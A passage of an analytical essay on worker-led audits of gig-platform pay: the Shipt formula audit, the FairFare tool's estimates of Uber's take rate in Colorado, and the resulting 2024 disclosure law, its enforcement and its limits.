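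Shipt had the data to calculate what all its orders would have paid under the old formula. It could have settled the matter by publishing the share of shoppers who had lost money, which would not have revealed the new formula. Instead it told Human Rights Watch that it "strongly" disputed the charge of opacity and that the formula's weights were "proprietary".

### The rougher estimate of hourly pay

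The audit's figures for hourly pay are much less reliable than its comparison of formulas. The screenshots showed when a shopper delivered each order but not when work began. Calacci and Pentland therefore defined a shift as the time from the first delivery of the day to the last. The average shift lasted 8.2 hours and the average order took 1.1 hours. By this definition, 35% of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage. In Ohio, where the minimum was $8.70, median hourly pay under the new formula was $7.57.

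A shift defined this way can include lunch breaks or work for other apps, which makes hourly pay look too low. Calacci and Pentland therefore call their estimate of hours an upper bound. That is not quite right, because the definition also leaves out the time spent on the first order, which makes hourly pay look too high. A shopper who makes deliveries at ten, eleven, noon and one o'clock appears to have completed four orders in three hours, but those three hours exclude the time spent shopping for the first order and driving it to the customer.

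The figures also leave out expenses and tips. Tips averaged more than $10 an order, although 26% of orders had none. If an order takes 1.1 hours, Shipt's national average of $21.97 per order works out at about $20 an hour with tips and before expenses. Leaving tips out is still defensible when measuring what Shipt itself pays. Human Rights Watch noted that California does not count tips towards the minimum wage.

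A shift paid below the minimum wage also does not show that Shipt broke the law, because independent contractors have no right to a minimum wage, as Human Rights Watch wrote in a September 2020 letter to the company. The organisation argued that Shipt had misclassified its shoppers and should have treated them as employees, but unless a court or legislature agrees, the minimum wage is only a benchmark for their pay.

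### Could workers repeat the audit?

The audit did well by its own first condition. The organisers had begun collecting data before Calacci arrived. Between meetings, they talked to individual shoppers about the pay change and brought the shoppers' concerns back to the group. The researchers advised on which questions the data could answer, which inevitably narrowed the choice. Most shoppers took part only through the organisers or by sending screenshots, so "worker-led" here means led by a small group of active workers and their allies.

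The project fell short on the second condition, as Calacci and Pentland acknowledge. When they published, no workers' group had used the Calculator without researchers. Setting it up and analysing the results still required someone with technical skills, and they call this dependence "a major weakness" of the work. They also do not know whether shoppers found the statistics useful, because they kept no record of who requested them. About 47% of workers sent all their orders on a single day.

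Control over the data was similarly limited. Shoppers could download or delete their own records, and organisers could export aggregate figures with a password that changed daily. Only the researchers had full access. Calacci and Pentland acknowledge that workers did not own the data. They suggest cooperatives as a possible model, or data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people who supplied it. The lack of worker ownership is awkward for a project meant to show the value of collective control, but understandable, since the records could reveal a person's entire income and someone had to be responsible for keeping them safe.

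*Data Tactics in Worker Advocacy Research*, which looks at twentieth-century American labour campaigns, argues that reformers who relied on certain data-based arguments for quick gains may have narrowed the debate over larger ones. It finds the same tension in digital workerism. The Shipt organisers partly avoided this problem because their main demand was the return of a published formula, which they could defend even though average pay had risen. Had they campaigned only on the claim that Shipt had cut pay, the company could have cited their own data as its strongest rebuttal.

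Later tools address some of these weaknesses. According to Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025), FairFare spares drivers most of the work of collecting screenshots. WeClock, an open-source app that Calacci helped to develop, records working conditions other than pay, such as hours, location and movement. It keeps the data on the worker's phone and lets the worker decide who else may see them, according to the Internet Health Report. In a 2022 interview with the report, Calacci said that WeClock was aimed more at traditional workplaces than at gig work, and that union leaders were using it to collect evidence of wage theft.

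## From audit to transparency law in Colorado

In Colorado, Calacci and her collaborators worked with a drivers' union that wanted data to get a law through the state legislature. Their tool, FairFare, estimates the take rate from drivers' trip records. In June 2024 the governor signed a bill that makes ride-hailing companies show drivers and riders the two figures needed to calculate this rate.

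### Choosing what to measure

The union tried and failed to pass a transparency bill in the 2023 session. Some organisers blamed their own poor preparation. They told Calacci and colleagues that legislators seemed to trust the platforms' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal company data. The union had mostly anecdotes and screenshots, which platforms often dismiss as cherry-picked. The researchers, who had a grant to build tools for community-led audits, contacted the organisers in June 2023. The organisers were already preparing for the 2024 session and welcomed the idea.

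Drivers first raised bonuses, because they suspected that platforms offered rewards for meeting a target and then kept drivers from reaching it. To test this, drivers would have had to screenshot offers that disappear after 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. In late July an organiser suggested looking at the take rate instead. Passengers had been telling drivers, sometimes angrily, what they paid, and drivers would calm them down by showing them what the driver was paid. Unlike a bonus offer, both amounts can still be looked up after the trip.

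The researchers proposed that drivers display a QR code that passengers could scan to report their fare. Drivers immediately saw that they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained, and that Uber might treat the code as banned advertising. The researchers dropped the plan. One of them then found Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves gig workers' payroll records. Argyle's records included the passenger's price for Uber but not for Lyft, so FairFare covers only Uber.

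### How drivers shared their records

A driver opens FairFare in a web browser, agrees to take part and logs in to their Uber account through Argyle. Argyle retrieves the driver's whole trip history and adds new trips every day. FairFare then texts the driver a short survey about what they think Uber's take rate is and what would be fair. It shows their actual average, highest and lowest rates only after the survey.

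Argyle is convenient, but drivers must trust another company with their data. Calacci and colleagues warn that Argyle might resell access to the records and that Uber might use a court order to learn who took part. They plan to replace Argyle with their own system. They keep names separate from trip data and delete a driver's records on request.

During the Colorado project, only the researchers could use the dashboard, so the organisers still depended on them for analysis. The researchers sent slides with charts and explanations to the union. *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024), a workshop proposal from a group that included some of FairFare's researchers, describes the governance of shared worker data as a fundamental open question.

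### How FairFare calculates the take rate

FairFare uses this formula for each trip:

Take rate = platform fees ÷ (rider price − tips) × 100

The calculation subtracts tips because they go to the driver. It also leaves out bonuses, taxes, toll refunds and other reimbursements. Uber has to pay costs such as insurance from its share, so the result is not its profit margin.

FairFare's headline figure appears to be the average of the platform's percentage cut from each trip. As with Uber's British fares, this average can differ from the platform's share of all the money riders pay. In a hypothetical example, one rider pays $10 and the driver receives $8, while another rider pays $40 and the driver receives $20. The platform takes 20% of the first fare and 50% of the second, an average of 35%, but it keeps 44% of the total. The average describes a typical trip, while the share of the total is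 more useful to a legislator who wants to know how fares are divided overall.

The union recruited 45 drivers by email, on WhatsApp and at the airport. Over 18 months they contributed records of 76,625 rides, some from as early as January 2017. The table gives averages per ride. The last column is calculated from the average fee, price and tip.

| Rides | Number | Rider price | Tip | Base pay | Platform fees | Average take rate | Platform's share of all money, without tips |
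|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76,625 | $24.71 | $2.82 | $13.60 | $7.44 | 30% | 34% |
| Surge | 9,756 | $30.64 | $3.36 | $13.80 | $10.38 | 31% | 38% |
| Airport | 9,461 | $58.74 | $7.54 | $30.12 | $17.31 | 29% | 34% |

When Uber raised prices because of high demand, known as surge pricing, riders paid about $6 more than the average for all rides. Drivers' base pay was only 20 cents higher, while Uber's fees were almost $3 higher. Drivers may have received some of the rest as bonuses, since $3.10 of the average surge price was not tip, base pay or platform fee, compared with $0.85 for all rides.

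Calacci and colleagues also report that Uber took a larger share of airport fares than of other fares, based on the most common take rate for each (28.5% versus 27.2%). The finding looks fragile, because neither measure in the table shows a higher rate for airport rides than for rides overall.

The rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and had fallen to about 24% by 2024. The drivers surveyed guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares, but it actually took 33%. They thought 21% would be fair.

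### What platforms must now disclose

The pay disclosure rules in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) took effect on 1 February 2025. When a platform offers a driver a ride, it must show the pay before tips, the estimated time and mileage including the drive to the pickup, and the direction and distance of the destination. After the ride, it must show the driver, on a single screen, what the rider paid, what the driver received and any tip. It must also show riders what they paid and what the driver received before inviting them to tip.

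Drivers also get a monthly summary of their pay, hours and miles, including time spent waiting for a ride. They can use it to calculate their hourly pay, a figure that researchers in Britain had to reconstruct from dozens of files. The law also requires platforms to explain why they have closed a driver's account and to reconsider if the driver objects. Platforms may not punish drivers for turning down rides.

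The law doesn't set a minimum wage or a maximum take rate, and platforms can keep their pay formulas secret. It doesn't use the term "take rate", so drivers have to calculate it themselves, and the result can be misleading. Suppose a rider pays $40, including a $5 toll that the platform refunds to the driver, and the driver receives $25 in pay. The law excludes refunds from the driver's figure, so the platform seems to have kept $15 when it kept $10.

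Uber made a similar objection in court. Rostain replies in *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements* that the figures also leave out drivers' costs. A rider who pays $70 may see that the driver gets $25, but not the cost of petrol or the nine minutes it took to reach the pickup.

Starting in August 2026, platforms must also report to the state twice a year. The reports cover every driver's pay, hours and mileage, as well as the price and driver pay for a representative sample of one ride in a thousand. They are public records, but before releasing them the state must remove identifying details and give the company a chance to object. They should eventually allow a better estimate of the take rate than FairFare's, because they include Lyft and do not depend on volunteers.

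### Compliance and enforcement

Uber sued three weeks before the disclosures were due, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech. Colorado Politics' *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025) reported that a judge refused to block the disclosures. Platforms began showing the figures that February, according to Rostain.

Uber also stopped Colorado riders from tipping during a trip and removed tools that let drivers choose where they were heading. It told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that it made the changes to comply with the law. Rostain points out that the law only requires platforms to show the fare information before the tipping option. Many drivers saw the loss of their area preferences as retaliation.

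Uber and the state settled the case in November 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). Three days after Uber moved to drop the suit, the state's labour division updated its guidance. The new version, Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion (“INFO”) #23B* (2025), says that platforms may accept tips before or during a ride if they first show the rider the expected price and pay. That would address one of Uber's complaints, though the update may be unrelated to the settlement.

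As of December 2026, the disclosure rules are in force and Uber has dropped its challenge. Enforcement relies heavily on complaints from drivers and riders, although the division can also open investigations itself. A platform that breaks the law may have to pay $1,000 to each person affected and a fine of $100 per violation, and drivers can sue. But the division often lets a company correct a mistake first, and it orders no penalty if the company was trying to comply and fixed the problem promptly. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1273* (2026) adds that state wage law encourages the division to waive most fines once a company complies. The number of fines is therefore a poor guide to how often platforms break the rules.

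### Did the data change the law?

The evidence that FairFare's figures are accurate is stronger than the evidence that they were useful to the union or changed the law. Two of the researchers took several Uber rides together, one as passenger and one as driver, and found that Argyle's records matched what both of them saw in the app.

The averages are less certain than the individual records. FairFare discards trips on which Uber lost money, for example because the rider had a discount, which raises the average take rate. An appendix gives the average rider price as $17.99, but this is less than the driver pay and fees listed beside it, so the $24.71 in the main results is more plausible. The 45 volunteers were recruited by a union and may not be typical of Colorado's drivers. Another 440 drivers from other states had a similar average take rate of 28%, but they were volunteers too.

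The evidence that the research was useful is a 45-minute interview with two of the union's officers in the summer of 2024. They said that it gave them a clearer idea of what to argue for, helped them "demand the need for transparency in our bill" and saved them from collecting a thousand screenshots. They wanted more local drivers in the data and comparisons between states with and without new laws. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that the officers were largely uncritical and may have been reluctant to find fault with researchers they hoped to keep working with. One of the researchers was also a part-time organiser for the union. Still, the officers would know whether they had felt better prepared.

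The claim that FairFare changed the law rests on the same interview. Calacci and colleagues conclude that the data "directly influenced language" in the law, but earlier in the paper they write that they "cannot trace specific phrases in the bill to our data". The more cautious statement fits the evidence better. The union had wanted a transparency law before FairFare existed. Colorado also passed a law on delivery apps in 2024, although FairFare had excluded deliveries from its analysis. The published dataset runs to November 2024, five months after the governor signed the bill, so the negotiators had less data than the paper's totals suggest.

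FairFare may still have made a difference. The researchers delivered their first report in October 2023, in time for the session, and well-prepared negotiators can improve a bill even if no phrase in it can be traced to the data they used. Successive drafts of the bill or interviews with legislators would be better evidence of FairFare's influence than the recollections of the bill's supporters.

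### Auditing AI from the bottom up

FairFare also illustrates why the people affected by an AI system should help investigate it. Developers can test a pay algorithm before release, but its effects depend on how riders and drivers respond and on what the company changes later. Drivers' trip records showed that Uber's share reached 44% and then fell to 24%, which no laboratory test could have shown in advance. Drivers also knew things that the researchers did not, such as why a QR code in the car could lead to someone losing their job.

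Calacci and colleagues add that outside auditors often depend on companies for data and access, and that platforms have been restricting both. Auditors can instead collect data from drivers, but Uber could try to block services like Argyle. Drivers' records also cannot show how Uber assigns rides or whether pay varies with drivers' demographics.

Calacci and colleagues concede that "audits alone do not achieve accountability", citing earlier research on auditing. An audit can show that a platform keeps 80% of a fare, but someone else has to make the platform explain or change it. They are also wary of disclosure laws, which they call "largely toothless" without analysis, monitoring and enforcement. Colorado's law does at least provide for a regulator and a right to sue.

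### Do numbers narrow what workers ask for?

*Data Tactics in Worker Advocacy Research* makes the more basic objection that arguing from data can win small gains while narrowing the debate over larger ones, a problem the Shipt organisers partly avoided. It describes past data-based campaigns as wagers, compromises and concessions that reformers made when workers were in a weak position, and urges researchers to support workers' direct action, with or without data.

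FairFare's experience partly supports this. The averages were less useful in the campaign than extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept 80% or more. Members believed that Uber took more than half of their fares, and when this turned out to be wrong, organisers looked for other data that matched what drivers were saying. A union that relies on numbers can end up defending the numbers instead of its members' complaints.

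But the union had good reason to want figures. It had already lost once to lobbyists with better data, and the lobbyists could still have used theirs if the union had refused to discuss figures. The focus on take rates did not exclude every other issue, since the 2024 law also protects drivers whose accounts are closed, a problem FairFare did not measure.

In 2026, drivers' groups went on to support a bill to stop platforms from keeping more than 20% of any fare, close to the 21% that FairFare's drivers had called fair. Colorado Independent Drivers United, which Westword credits with leading the campaign for the 2024 law, testified in favour. Uber and Lyft opposed the bill, and a Senate committee rejected it six to three, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1273* (2026).

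That bill shows how a metric can shape even an ambitious demand. A cap on the take rate guarantees drivers a share of each fare, but not a decent income. A driver who keeps 80% of a few low fares and spends most of the day waiting will still earn very little. The monthly summaries required by the 2024 law include waiting time, so drivers could use them to argue for a minimum hourly wage instead.
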